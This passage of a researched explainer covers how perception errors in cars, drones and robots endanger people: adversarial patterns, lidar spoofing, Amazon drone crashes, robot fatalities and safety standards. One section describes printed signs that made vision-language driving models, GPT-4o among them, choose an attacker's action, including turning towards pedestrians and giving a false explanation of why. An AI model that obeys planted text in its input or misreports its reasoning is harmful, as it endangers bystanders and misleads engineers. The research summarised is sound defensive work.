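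Wang and colleagues then redesigned the patterns to work best at the distances where the car still had time to stop. The share of runs with a violation rose from zero to about 70% on average. The original attacks had failed partly because their designers had not considered the car's braking distance, so their failure is weak evidence of what a better-informed attacker could do.

The team also tested a published T-shirt pattern, with a pedestrian in place of the stop sign. Here even the original pattern caused collisions, which the paper's summary does not mention. The table shows the share of simulated runs in which the car hit the pedestrian, with the original pattern and with the redesigned one.

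| Speed | YOLO-v2 | YOLO-v3 | YOLO-v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 20%, then 50% | 0%, then 50% | 0%, then 70% |
| 30 mph | 100%, then 100% | 50%, then 100% | 10%, then 80% |
| 35 mph | 100%, then 100% | 80%, then 100% | 60%, then 90% |

Speed matters so much because the original pattern rarely worked close to the camera. At 5 to 10 metres, it hid the wearer in fewer than 7% of frames. At 25 mph, a car could stop in about 10 metres, so it had a fair chance of detecting her in time. At 35 mph, it needed about 20 metres to stop, and the pattern still often hid her at that distance.

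These collisions were simulated under conditions that favoured the attacker. The researchers had full access to each detector, added the T-shirt pattern to video digitally, and gave the car only a camera. They write that the effect on real vehicles "remains unclear". They also suggest checking camera detections against lidar, which would make the attack harder but not impossible.

### What happened with production cars

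The same group later tested stop-sign and speed-limit-sign attacks on four popular 2023 and 2024 car models whose cameras read traffic signs (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*). They printed patterns based on three published methods and drove each car past the altered signs in a rooftop car park, three times for each set-up. They agreed with the manufacturers not to say which model gave which result.

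Of the 30 set-ups, 28 had no effect, and the other two hid a stop sign from one of the cars every time. In the original papers, the three methods had succeeded in about 52% of attempts on average when researchers transferred them to unfamiliar detectors, compared with under 7% on the production cars. The lower average understates the risk for the vulnerable model, because two of the six patterns tried on its stop-sign recognition worked.

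The average is probably low partly because cars keep detected signs in memory. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, and waited for up to a minute. Three of the four cars kept responding as if the sign were there until they had driven past its position. An attacker trying to hide a sign from such a car must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while a single success is enough to make the car report a sign that does not exist.

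Suppose there are n such moments and the attack works at each with probability q, independently of the others. Then:

chance of hiding a real sign = q^n

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If an attack has an independent 50% chance of working at each of ten moments, it has about a 0.1% chance of hiding the sign at all ten and a 99.9% chance of creating a false one at least once. Real successes come in runs, so the true gap would be smaller.

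The tests covered signs in bright sunshine at 5 mph, the car park's speed limit, so we can learn little from them about pedestrians. The memory that protected the signs would also help a pedestrian less. A car can safely store a stop sign's position for a minute because the sign doesn't move, but people do, and trackers typically drop an object within about three seconds of last detecting it.

Making a car detect an object that isn't there may be more practical for an attacker than hiding a pedestrian, because the attacker can leave a poster on the road and doesn't need to alter anything the victim is wearing. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) presents posters computed to look like ordinary road surface but cause camera-based detectors to report a vehicle. In digital tests at 7 to 10 metres, the detectors reported a vehicle within 2 metres of the poster's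 centre in 37% to 63% of attempts. The likely result is needless hard braking.

### Hiding objects from lidar

A printed pattern should do little to lidar, which measures shape and distance. An attacker who wants to hide someone from it has to interfere with its laser pulses or change the shape of something it scans. *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (2023) describes three attacks on lidar. In the first, a device sends pulses into the sensor that look like reflections from an object that isn't there. In the second, the pulses hide a real object. The third attack uses a physical object whose shape detection software fails to recognise, and it can affect more than one lidar at a time.

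To hide an object from a lidar, an attacker replaces the object's true distance readings with false ones. A device picks up the lidar's pulses and sends back its own after a controlled delay, so that the object's points seem to lie somewhere else. *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2021), which introduced this attack, assumes that an attacker can move up to 200 points within a horizontal angle of 10 degrees. Once enough points have moved, too few remain for the detector to register the object.

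*You Can't See Me* (2022) describes a reduced-scale experiment that removed every point of a traffic cone from a lidar's readings. The cone stood 2 to 4 metres away, and the attack had to cover an angle of 4 to 6 degrees. A person half a metre wide takes up about 7 degrees at 4 metres and less than 2 degrees at 20 metres. That angle would therefore cover the more distant person, but a pedestrian close to the car may return more points than the attacking device can replace.

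An attack is harder to aim on a street than on a bench. In the cone experiment, each setting lasted about 20 turns of the lidar. At ten turns a second, a common rate, that takes two seconds, during which a car at 25 mph travels 22 metres. The device would have to stay pointed at a small sensor on the car the whole time. It also has to get the delay right, so a lidar that fires its pulses at unpredictable intervals should be harder to fool.

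*SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on driving sensors, describes how hiding an object from a car's lidar could lead to a crash. False pulses make the lidar miss the object, so the car leaves it out of its combined list of objects, plans a bad path, and hits it. According to the survey, the attack must be almost continuous, the object must be close and moving, and the car must give the lidar more weight than its other sensors when it combines their data.

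A pedestrian crossing the road would meet the conditions of being close and moving, but the attack's other conditions are harder to meet. The spoofing device usually affects only one lidar, and Waymo's current cars have four, as well as cameras and radar. A car that trusts lidar over its other sensors when they disagree would still be vulnerable if the attacker spoofed the lidar it was using to detect the pedestrian.

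### Written signs that a driving model obeys

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) describes vision-language-action models that receive the navigation goal and a description of the scene as text, then choose how to drive. Developers hope the model's general knowledge will help the car in situations missing from its driving data. But a model that takes instructions as text may also follow text that a stranger places in front of the camera.

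*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether printed signs could make a driving system choose an attacker's action. The system was DriveLM, which answers a series of questions about the road before choosing an action, run with two general-purpose models. On images not used to design the signs, GPT-4o chose the attacker's action 82% of the time, compared with 2% when there was no sign. For the smaller InternVL2.5, the sign raised the figure from 33% to 51%. Both models are now old, and the study used them without special training for driving.

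They then tried printed signs on a small robot car with another robot parked directly in its path. The correct command was to stop.

| Share of camera images on which the model told the car to go | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No sign | 4% | 17% |
| Sign on the robot ahead | 88% | 54% |
| Sign beside the robot ahead | 93% | 42% |

InternVL2.5 would have driven into the other robot about one time in six even without an attack, so it isn't safe enough to drive a car. GPT-4o's results are more worrying, because it usually got the answer right until a sign appeared. In its written reasoning, GPT-4o mentioned the robot ahead and the risk of a collision, but then told the car to go on because the sign suggested that this was safe.

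In a street scene, GPT-4o at first told the car to brake for pedestrians. With a sign in view, it still identified the pedestrians but chose to turn left, towards people crossing. Every other attack in this section works by making the car miss something or report something false. Here the model had found the people correctly, so a better pedestrian detector would not have helped.

A hand-held sign with a simple order did not always work. In two examples, DriveLM ignored the sign and stopped for pedestrians, though in one of them the same word on a sign with different colours made it go. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked, so people nearby might not understand what the sign was for.

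Ignoring all text would not solve the problem, because drivers have to obey some of it. In one example from *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a driving model took an advertisement as a direction and turned right. In another, it followed a user's instruction to drive forward despite a "Road Closed" sign. Human drivers know that a road sign has authority and a billboard does not, mostly from where it stands and who is likely to have put it there. The model has to learn that difference, and an attacker can imitate most of the cues.

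### Do end-to-end models avoid the problem?

An end-to-end network that turns camera images straight into steering has no "pedestrian" score for a pattern to lower. It also has no labels to switch between, which was part of what went wrong in Uber's software in Tempe. An attacker can still target the steering. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) demonstrates this on model-sized cars. Each car's network used images of the road to predict a point to steer towards, without identifying any objects.

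The researchers projected false lane lines onto the track as a car approached, and its steering changed sharply. The car's computer did not slow down or report an error, because the network was processing the image normally. The cars moved at only 1 to 2 metres per second, had one camera and no defences, and were following lines rather than avoiding people. The experiment shows that removing labels does not remove the weakness. It does not show how a full-sized system would behave near a pedestrian.

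The lack of labels also makes an attack harder to find. In a modular car, an engineer can see from the list of objects that a person was missing. A pure end-to-end network leaves only a bad steering command, which could have many causes. This is a good reason to prefer mixed designs such as Waymo's, which still output explicit objects and check the planned path separately. But if the pattern hides the pedestrian from the network that produces both the plan and the list of objects, the separate check will not detect the error.

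A vision-language model's written explanation of its decision can be unreliable evidence of what went wrong. When the sign made GPT-4o turn left at the crossing, its explanation was that the traffic signal and road markings indicated a left turn. An engineer reading only that explanation might have looked for a fault in how the model recognizes traffic lights.

### How serious is the threat?

These attacks are worth taking seriously partly because a printed pattern or sign is cheap, and anyone who finds one that works on a car can use it on every car running the same software. In the tests on production cars, the two successful patterns worked on every attempt. Attacks can also be improved: stop-sign attacks that never affected the simulated car succeeded in most runs once the researchers had allowed for braking distance. Because the pedestrian simulations gave the car only a camera, they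 are most relevant to driver-assistance systems that have no lidar.

To succeed, an attack's pattern has to fool an unfamiliar detector, at the right distance, for long enough to defeat the tracker. If the car has other sensors, the attack must defeat them too, or the car must give them too little weight. No study described here met all these conditions in a test with a full-sized car and a pedestrian. Production cars resisted most of the sign attacks, though their makers are not known to have built any defence against them.

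An attacker also has little motive to use patterned clothing, because the victim would have to wear it and there are simpler ways to harm a pedestrian. An accident is more plausible, since people may wear such patterns to avoid surveillance cameras without considering that a car's detector might miss them too. Signs and laser devices are different because an attacker can use them against someone else.

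The lack of documented attacks is some evidence that they are rare, but crash records might not reveal one. The records would look much the same whether the car failed to detect a pedestrian because of a printed pattern or because of a dark coat. To identify an attack, investigators would have to suspect the pattern and test it on the car's own software.

Accidental detection failures are a larger danger than deliberate attacks for now. In the IIHS tests, reflective strips kept two of the three cars from detecting a pedestrian, as adversarial patterns are meant to do, although nobody had designed the strips to fool a car.

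## What do perception errors do to drones?

A perception error can make a drone cut its motors in mid-air, fly into a crane or a cable, or land where someone is standing. Since late 2024, Amazon's delivery drones have shut down in flight, hit a crane and hit overhead cables. None of those crashes seriously injured anyone, but a drone has fewer ways than a car to make itself safe once it has misread its surroundings.

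### Why a drone has less room for error

A drone's software has to track the drone's height throughout the flight, which a car's software doesn't need to do because the road holds the car up. The drone's software must also detect obstacles above and below as well as ahead, and some of these, such as cables, are very thin. If a drone's camera spreads a 90-degree view over 4,000 pixels, a cable one centimetre thick fills a whole pixel only within about 25 metres. Farther away, it blends into whatever is behind it.

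Extra sensors would help, but they add weight. Amazon's current drone, the MK30, has a maximum weight of 82 pounds, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) on a test crash. It carries packages of up to five pounds, so each extra pound of sensors could reduce the maximum payload by a fifth of that amount.

A drone can't pull over the way a car can. It can hover only while its battery lasts and its propellers work, and then it has to come down. The MK30 cruises on its wings at about 67 mph, so it must change back to vertical flight before it can hover.

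Even a light-show drone can badly injure someone. One hit a seven-year-old boy at about 45 mph at a 2024 holiday show in Orlando, and he needed open-heart surgery. The NTSB blamed a misplaced flight area and an outdated virtual boundary rather than a perception error, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026).

### Two drones that switched off in the air

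On 16 December 2024, two MK30 drones crashed at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. The first cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet, and four minutes later the second did the same at 183 feet. Wrong lidar readings had made the software register a landing, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which republished a Bloomberg investigation. Ignoring air resistance, an object that falls from 217 feet lands in under four seconds at about 80 mph.

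The NTSB blamed "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", according to the record copied in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. DroneDJ (2025) explains that the update had made the lidar more sensitive, so rain could produce false readings. Bloomberg and FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* agree about the update but not about the rain. Bloomberg described light rain that morning, while FLYING reports that the agency's final report recorded none in the area.

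Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had a safeguard against this kind of error. Besides the lidar, it carried two squat switches, metal prongs that the ground pushes in on landing. The software registered a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed, so a false lidar reading alone could not have stopped the motors. Amazon left the switches off the MK30, which drops packages from about 13 feet instead of landing in customers' gardens.

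Amazon called it irresponsible to assume that the old sensors would have prevented the crashes, and said it had found other ways to do their job. Nobody has repeated the flights with the switches fitted. But rain cannot push in the switches' metal prongs, and the MK30's software evidently registered a landing at over 180 feet, so whatever replaced the switches did not prevent the error that day.

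The two mistakes also have very different consequences. A drone that leaves its motors running after landing wastes some battery and may endanger someone who walks up to it, but one that stops them too early falls with no way to recover. The software should therefore require much stronger evidence to cut the power than to take a reversible action, such as slowing the descent.

Amazon paused its commercial drone deliveries in January 2025. It said the crashes were not the "primary reason" and pointed to dust in Arizona, which could also distort altitude readings. The US Federal Aviation Administration approved changes to the altitude system in March, and deliveries resumed in April. Amazon says the drone now uses several sensor inputs, so one wrong lidar reading can no longer cause a crash. It declined to explain how the inputs work together, so outsiders can't judge whether rain or dust could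 cause errors in several of them at once.

### A crane that went up after the morning check

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. Amazon relied partly on ground crews to find such obstacles by scanning the area from rooftops each morning and around midday. That day they scanned at 6:58 a.m. and found nothing in the way. Workers raised the crane between 7:30 and 8:00, and the first drone struck it at 9:49, according to the official record copied in NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025).

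The crane's boom reached about 197 feet, and the planned route was at about 200. The first drone flew straight and level until its data stopped, so its track shows no attempt to avoid the crane. The track doesn't show whether the drone's sensors missed the boom or detected it too late. At 67 mph, a drone that can brake at half the acceleration due to gravity needs about 90 metres to stop, so it would have to detect the boom from at least that far away.

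The second crash was easier to prevent. The record of that flight, NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025), shows that the drone left the delivery centre at 9:56, seven minutes after the first collision. It took the same route and hit the crane while the operator was still looking into the first strike. A rule closing a route after the loss of a drone would have kept the second one on the ground, but it would also have interrupted deliveries whenever a drone lost contact for a harmless reason.

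Both drones' batteries caught fire. The NTSB recorded no injuries, although local reports mentioned one person treated for smoke inhalation, according to Particle.news' *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane*. Shepardson (2025) reported for Reuters, in *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*, that Amazon stopped its Arizona deliveries the next day and planned to resume them a day later. Amazon's internal review found no fault in the system, and the company added visual inspections for moving obstructions.

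The NTSB's factual reports name no probable cause. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, a lobby group for private pilots, argued that two crashes into the same obstacle pointed to a "systemic problem". That argument is more convincing than Amazon's finding of no fault. The drones may have worked as designed, but the design let them fly for hours with outdated information about obstacles in their airspace. More inspections reduce the time drones fly with outdated information, but only onboard detection could eliminate it.

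Cables are harder still, because they hang low over the gardens where the drones deliver. Amazon says it flies nearly 6,000 times a day, so such crashes are rare, but two of its MK30 drones have hit cables. In Waco, Texas, in November 2025, one clipped an internet cable as it climbed away from a delivery, then landed safely with damaged propellers. A year later, in Huntington Woods, Michigan, another climbed into a fibre-optic cable after delivering shampoo, lost a propeller and came down on the neighbour's garage, according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. The FAA opened an investigation.

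### Finding a place with nobody in it

When Amazon's MK30 drone cannot continue its flight, it makes what the company calls a safe contingent landing, changing to vertical flight and scanning its surroundings for a clear spot. *ViVa-SAFELAND* (2025) describes an earlier research method that finds several zones without people and tracks them over time, since somebody may walk into one during the descent. In *Drones that Think on their Feet* (2025), an AI model ranks photos of possible landing places. The drone then takes a close-up of the chosen place, and the model confirms or cancels the landing.

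A missed person matters more when a drone is looking for an empty place than in many road scenes. A car may miss a pedestrian who was never in its way, but the drone heads for places where it has detected nobody, including any where it has missed someone.

Suppose a drone is over a busy park with five possible landing places, each with one person in it, and its detector misses a person 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one place looks empty is:

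1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

The drone would choose that place. If a close-up check also misses 10% of people, but for unrelated reasons, the chance that some place passes both checks falls to about 5%. In practice the reasons are often related, as they are for cars, so a second check probably helps less than this.

The threshold for rejecting a landing site is also hard to set, because a failing drone may not have enough power to keep searching. *Drones that Think on their Feet* tells its model to approve a surface that appears flat, unobstructed and free of people, and to refuse only on "clear evidence of danger", which favours landing in doubtful cases. It also tells the model to ignore shadows unless they clearly indicate a hazard, although a standing person's shadow can be easier to see from straight above than the person.

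A landing site that is empty now may not stay empty. *A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing* (2026) accounts for this by combining satellite images with information about nearby places and events. One sample question lists four candidate sites and a football match nearby at 9 a.m. on a Thursday. The paper reports that this approach identified risks considerably more accurately than the methods it was compared with. However, the model runs on remote computers, which causes delay and makes it unavailable if the drone loses its connection, one of the failures that can force a landing. Printed signs can also mislead models that read text, as the driving experiments with GPT-4o showed.

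Accurate detection alone doesn't guarantee a safe landing. *ViVa-SAFELAND* criticises earlier studies for testing only the neural networks and not the landing itself. Amazon tested a complete drone, the MK30, at Pendleton in February 2025. Staff deliberately put a cart in the delivery area, and while the MK30 hovered above the cart, an employee flew another drone over the MK30. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended to avoid it, but hit the cart. After coming to rest on the ground, it took off again without a command, began to oscillate and crashed.

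The NTSB found that the drone had failed to keep clear of an obstacle, and the operator reported no mechanical fault beforehand. The drone avoided one hazard by moving into another, a problem that testing the detector alone would not have revealed. On a real delivery, a child could have been standing where the cart was. This was a single trial that Amazon had made difficult, so it gives no failure rate.

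### Drones that follow a person

Some drones follow a chosen person by camera, for filming or surveillance. A drone with no other way of measuring distance can estimate it from how large the person looks:

height in the image = constant × real height ÷ distance

When a person being followed by a drone walks away, the tracker's box around them shrinks, and the drone flies closer until the box returns to its usual size. *FlyTrap* (2025) exploits this with an umbrella whose adversarial pattern makes the tracker report too small a box, so the drone closes in although the person hasn't moved. If the reported box is always 40% of its true height, a drone set to follow at 10 metres will settle at 4. If the drone gets close enough, someone could catch it, or it could hit the person it is following.

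The researchers designed the pattern to keep working as the drone approaches and the umbrella fills more of the image. One proposed defence checks whether the tracked box, body points and pose change consistently, as they would for a real person. *FlyTrap* adapts the pattern to imitate human movement and appearance to get past such checks. A sensor that measures distance directly, such as a small lidar, should be harder to fool with a printed pattern, and using it to enforce a fixed minimum distance would limit the damage. The sensor would add weight to a drone that may be small enough to fit in a backpack.

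### Military target recognition

Published accuracy figures for military target recognition are few and old. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding targets in drone and satellite images. In snow, Maven's figure fell below 30%. Newer models may do much better. The figures also don't measure how often Maven labelled a civilian truck as a tank, which is the error most likely to kill a bystander. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to confirm every label. A human check does little good unless the person has time to look at the image and at evidence other than the label.

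## How do robots that work among people fail to recognise them?

On 8 November 2023, news agencies reported that a robot in South Korea had crushed a man to death after mistaking him for a box of vegetables. Police corrected the story a day later, saying the robot was a simple machine for moving boxes and its sensors were built to find boxes, not people. The more likely cause is that nothing stopped its arm from moving while the man was within reach.

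Newer robots that share pavements, corridors and homes with people do have software for detecting them. Their mistakes are closer to those of self-driving cars. They misjudge where someone will go, or they stop where stopping does harm.

### What happened in Goseong

The man was in his 40s and worked for a company that installs industrial robots. On the evening of 7 November he was checking the sensor of a robot that lifted boxes of bell peppers onto pallets at a packing plant in Goseong county. The robot's arm pressed him against a conveyor belt, crushing his face and chest.

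The police confirmed how he died and what kind of machine killed him, but the claim that the robot mistook him for a box was an early guess. Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* reports it as what officers believed on the first day. The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023) attributes it to police, via the Yonhap news agency, and qualifies it with "appears".

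By the Thursday, the officer leading the investigation was describing a machine that "simply picks up boxes and puts them on pallets", according to CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023). A second officer, who spoke anonymously, said security footage showed the man carrying a box near the robot, which had probably triggered the machine. He called it "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box".

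If the second officer is right, the sensor, which was built to detect boxes, correctly detected one that the man was holding. Software that also recognised the man might have saved him, but so would a much simpler rule that stops the arm from moving while a person is inside its working area.

Kim's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* reports that police told the Associated Press that early evidence pointed to human error more than to the machine, though they were still checking for defects and poor design. Human error is a weak explanation by itself, because someone testing a sensor has to stand near a machine with the power on and will eventually make a mistake. Engineers have a hand-held switch for this work that lets the robot move only while the person keeps it pressed. It is unclear from the police accounts whether the worker had one, so it is reasonable to infer, but not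 established, that safeguards were missing.

The same gap is plainer in the death of a second man in Goseong in September 2026, when a palletising robot crushed him at a food factory. According to the company, staff had stopped the robot to fix a fault, then sent the workers out and restarted it without noticing that he was still inside, tidying goods on a pallet (이, 2026, *고성 오뚜기 관계사 공장서 노동자 끼임 사망 사고…경찰 등 조사*, Seoul Shinmun). A sensor that blocked any restart while something was in the cell would not have needed to identify him either.

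A warehouse robot killed a 27-year-old man at an Australian distribution centre in September 2024. WorkSafe Victoria's *Department store and robotics supplier charged after warehouse fatality* (2026) sets out the charges against the retailer Myer and the supplier GeekPlus. The regulator alleges that Myer had no barrier that cut the power when someone entered the robots' area, and that both companies let people in while the robots were running. None of the charges concerns what the robots recognised. The allegations had not reached trial when WorkSafe published them.

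South Korea recorded 355 casualties from industrial robots between 2011 and 2020, including 29 deaths, according to Asia Business Daily. In 187 cases the machine caught or pinched the victim, and 121 cases were collisions.

### How a robot can stop without recognising anyone

Traditional industrial robots work inside cages, as Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues describe in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*. Where people have to come and go, engineers can replace part of the fence with a safety sensor, such as a laser scanner that measures the distance to whatever is nearby. If anything enters the protected zone, the robot slows down or stops. The sensor doesn't classify what it detects, so the robot responds the same way to a standing worker, a crouching worker and a stray trolley. Similarly, Cruise's software treated an unidentified object as "occupied space" and braked for it.

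A robot arm that stops for any object in its zone will have false alarms. A trolley left in the wrong place halts production, but a factory can train its staff to keep the zone clear, and a halted arm seldom endangers anyone.

This simplicity also makes the sensor easier to certify. Safety engineers rate each protective function by its performance level, which limits how often it may fail dangerously. Level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. The rating covers faults in the sensor and its circuits, but a neural network running on flawless hardware can still miss a person because of their clothes or posture. Showing that such misses are equally rare would take an enormous amount of testing, since a million hours at ten frames a second is 36 billion frames.

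The size of the zone comes from a calculation in ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots*, a specification from the International Organization for Standardization for robots that work beside people. The robot must have stopped before a person walking straight at it can arrive. Simplified, the formula for the protective separation distance is:

distance = human approach + robot travel + stopping distance + margins

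The human approach is the person's speed multiplied by the sum of the robot's reaction and stopping times, since the person keeps walking until the robot stops. Robot travel is the robot's speed multiplied by only its reaction time. The margins allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot, and for how far a hand can reach into the zone before the sensor detects it.

In this example, a person walks at 1.6 metres per second and a robot moves at 1.0 metre per second. The robot reacts in 0.2 seconds, then slows evenly to a stop in 0.3 seconds. The second column below shows the same robot if its software takes an extra half second to decide that the object is a person.

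| | Stops for anything | Recognises a person first |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 0.2 s | 0.7 s |
| Human approach | 0.80 m | 1.60 m |
| Robot travel | 0.20 m | 0.70 m |
| Stopping distance | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Total before margins | 1.15 m | 2.45 m |

The half second adds 1.3 metres to the separation distance, because the person and the robot are approaching each other at a combined 2.6 metres per second. If the sensor detects only legs and the margin for an outstretched arm is 0.85 metres, the total distance becomes 2.0 metres without the half second and 3.3 metres with it. The floor area that has to stay empty around the robot grows from about 13 square metres to 34.

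Half a second is a reasonable figure for recognition. A tracker that requires four detections in a row, at ten frames a second, takes about 0.3 seconds to confirm an object, and the classifier and planner take time too.

Slowing the robot considerably reduces the distance it needs. At a quarter of the speed, with the same braking, the robot that stops for anything needs only 0.5 metres before margins are added. The one that waits for a label needs 1.4 metres, which is more than the robot that stops for anything needed at full speed. In what the standards call speed and separation monitoring, the robot therefore slows as a person comes closer and stops at the minimum distance, as InMotion's *Cobot Safety* explains.

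### Delivery robots on the pavement

A pavement is too narrow for such distances. If a robot 0.6 metres wide meets a person half a metre wide on a pavement two metres across, the gap between them can be at most 0.9 metres. At 1.0 metre per second, the robot would need 1.15 metres even without margins. A robot that halted whenever anyone came near would hardly move on a busy street. To keep going, it has to predict that an approaching person will walk past it, so it depends on path prediction, as a car does.

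On 12 September 2025 in West Hollywood, Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy, filmed a Serve Robotics delivery robot swerving repeatedly into the path of his mobility scooter before braking in front of him. The video had more than 26 million views within two weeks (Disability Scoop, *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy*, 2025). Chaney said that the robot blocked him, cut him off and stopped, so that his scooter hit it, "and then it backed into me" (Fox Business, *Man with cerebral palsy films delivery robot colliding with mobility scooter*).

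Serve said the robot "came to a full stop after attempting to cede the right of way", according to Inside Edition's *Disabled Man In Mobility Scooter Upset After Serve Robotics Cart Clash* (2025). The aggregator Particle News adds that Serve denied the robot had reversed and blamed an error in predicting what Chaney meant to do. If so, the robot had detected him and stopped as its designers intended. But a scooter cannot sidestep and needs room to brake, so stopping dead in front of one is a poor fallback, meaning what a machine does when it cannot go on safely.

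A robot that gets stuck can also block people's way. In CBS News' *Ambulance collides with food delivery robot in Hollywood, no injuries reported* (2026), Mikie Friedman, a West Hollywood resident with poor balance, described a robot that stopped on her steep street and left her no way round it.

The fault looks more basic in a case at Arizona State University. In September 2023 a 73-year-old parking attendant waited for a Starship Technologies robot to pass, then walked behind it. The robot reversed and knocked her down. It drove off a short way, then abruptly reversed towards her again as she lay on the ground, according to a police report obtained by 404 Media. She had back pain and a four-inch cut on her arm. The Verge's *You might get offered promo codes* (2024) reports that video confirmed her account.

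To avoid reversing into the woman, the robot only had to detect that something was behind it, not recognise her as a person. Either its sensors did not cover the space behind it well enough, or its software did not let their readings stop it from reversing. Her lawsuit alleges that both the software and the sensors were defective, according to FOX 10 Phoenix. Arizona gives delivery robots the same rights and responsibilities as pedestrians, and KJZZ (2026) reports that a jury may soon decide who is liable when one of them injures somebody.

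A 32-year-old cyclist says that a robot made by Avride cut in front of him in Jersey City in October 2025, and that he went over his handlebars and suffered concussion and a broken collarbone. Bystanders reportedly blocked the robot with their legs when it tried to leave and finish its delivery. Avride said its robots strictly follow traffic and safety rules, but declined to discuss the case because of the legal proceedings. It says on its website that the robot's ultrasonic sensors stop it at once if something unexpected appears in its path, and that it never collides with people. The Seoul Shinmun report *배달 로봇 때문에 뇌진탕·골절” 자전거 타다 추락한 30대 美남성, 소송 예고* (이, 2026) covers both the accident and the website's claim.

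Avride's promise applies when the robot is about to run into someone, but does little for a cyclist who is about to run into the robot. At 5 metres per second, a cyclist who first sees the robot 5 metres ahead reaches it in one second, and needs much of that time to react. Even if the robot stops instantly, it is still in the way. The separation formula has the same limitation, because it guarantees only that the robot is motionless when the person arrives.

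Robots also cause crashes between other people's vehicles. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a robot drove into traffic in Estonia in 2026 and caused a collision with a bus that injured nine people. In Los Angeles, an ambulance carrying a patient collided with a Coco robot. Nobody was hurt, but a second ambulance had to complete the journey.

### Robots that have to touch people, or can fall on them

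A care robot that helps someone out of bed has to touch them, so it cannot rely on keeping a safe distance. For such work the collaborative standards offer another method, power and force limiting, in which the robot may touch a person but cannot press hard enough to injure them. The safe force varies with the body part and the person. A force that is harmless against a forearm can damage an eye, and a frail patient may fall from a nudge that a factory worker would ignore. To adjust its force, the robot has to recognise where the person's head is and whether they are steady on their feet.

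When a care robot uses recognition to decide whether it may touch something, a recognition error is more dangerous than a slow reaction. A robot that stops for any object will still stop if it misidentifies one, but a care robot that mistakes a face for a pillow could push harder. A sensible design would therefore let recognition make the robot gentler or slower, but keep a fixed force limit regardless of what the robot recognises. The limit protects the patient but also restricts how heavy a person the robot can lift.

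Humanoid robots have to detect people earlier than an arm bolted to the floor does, because they can fall when their power is cut. A fixed arm with good brakes stays where it is, but a robot on two legs must constantly adjust its balance to stay upright, so cutting its power may bring it down on the person the shutdown was meant to protect. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, from a component maker that takes part in the standards work, calls this a unique challenge. A robot 1.7 metres tall can hit someone up to about 1.7 metres away as it falls, farther than the 1.15 metres in the worked example. It needs enough warning to crouch or step back under control.

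### What the new standards cover

ISO published new editions of its two-part industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, in 2025. They incorporate the collaborative-robot specification, including separation monitoring and force limiting, according to IBF Solutions. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* also covers restart interlocks, minimum separation distances and enabling devices, the hand-held switches a technician needs when testing a live robot. These measures are relevant to the deaths in Goseong.

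The new editions are more flexible about reliability. *More safety for humans and machines*, by the sensor manufacturer SICK, explains that the old standard often required level d for every safety function, while the new one sets a level for each function according to its risk. IBF Solutions says that very weak robots usually need only level b, which allows up to ten dangerous failures in a million hours. The requirements concern whether a protective function works when triggered, and a robot can meet many of them without distinguishing a person from a pallet.

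None of this applies to a robot in a shop or a living room, because ISO (2025) excludes service and consumer robots to which the public has access. Those come under ISO 13482, which dates from 2014. A second edition has reached the final draft stage. ISO says it covers service robots in personal and commercial use and sets safety requirements for the conditions of physical contact.

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, thinks the draft does too little. It covers hazard identification and risk assessment but sets no limits and proposes no test methods, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). There is a case for leaving out limits, because a vacuum cleaner and a patient lift could hardly share one force limit. The lack of test methods is harder to defend, because it leaves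 buyers with no common way to compare how reliably two robots detect a person lying on the floor.

When ISO received a proposal for a safety standard for self-balancing robots, it had none. According to the proposal, the rules for driverless trucks exclude these robots, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving about, and ISO 13482 does not cover factories. The resulting draft, ISO 25785-1, has reached committee stage, but its published scope is limited to industrial environments, so it would not cover a humanoid sold for the home. Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM argues in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* (2025) that existing standards were written for static, isolated machines and do not address loss of balance or people with no training. In homes, those people include children, who may run up to a robot and hug its legs.

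## How does a face recognition system tell a live face from a fake?

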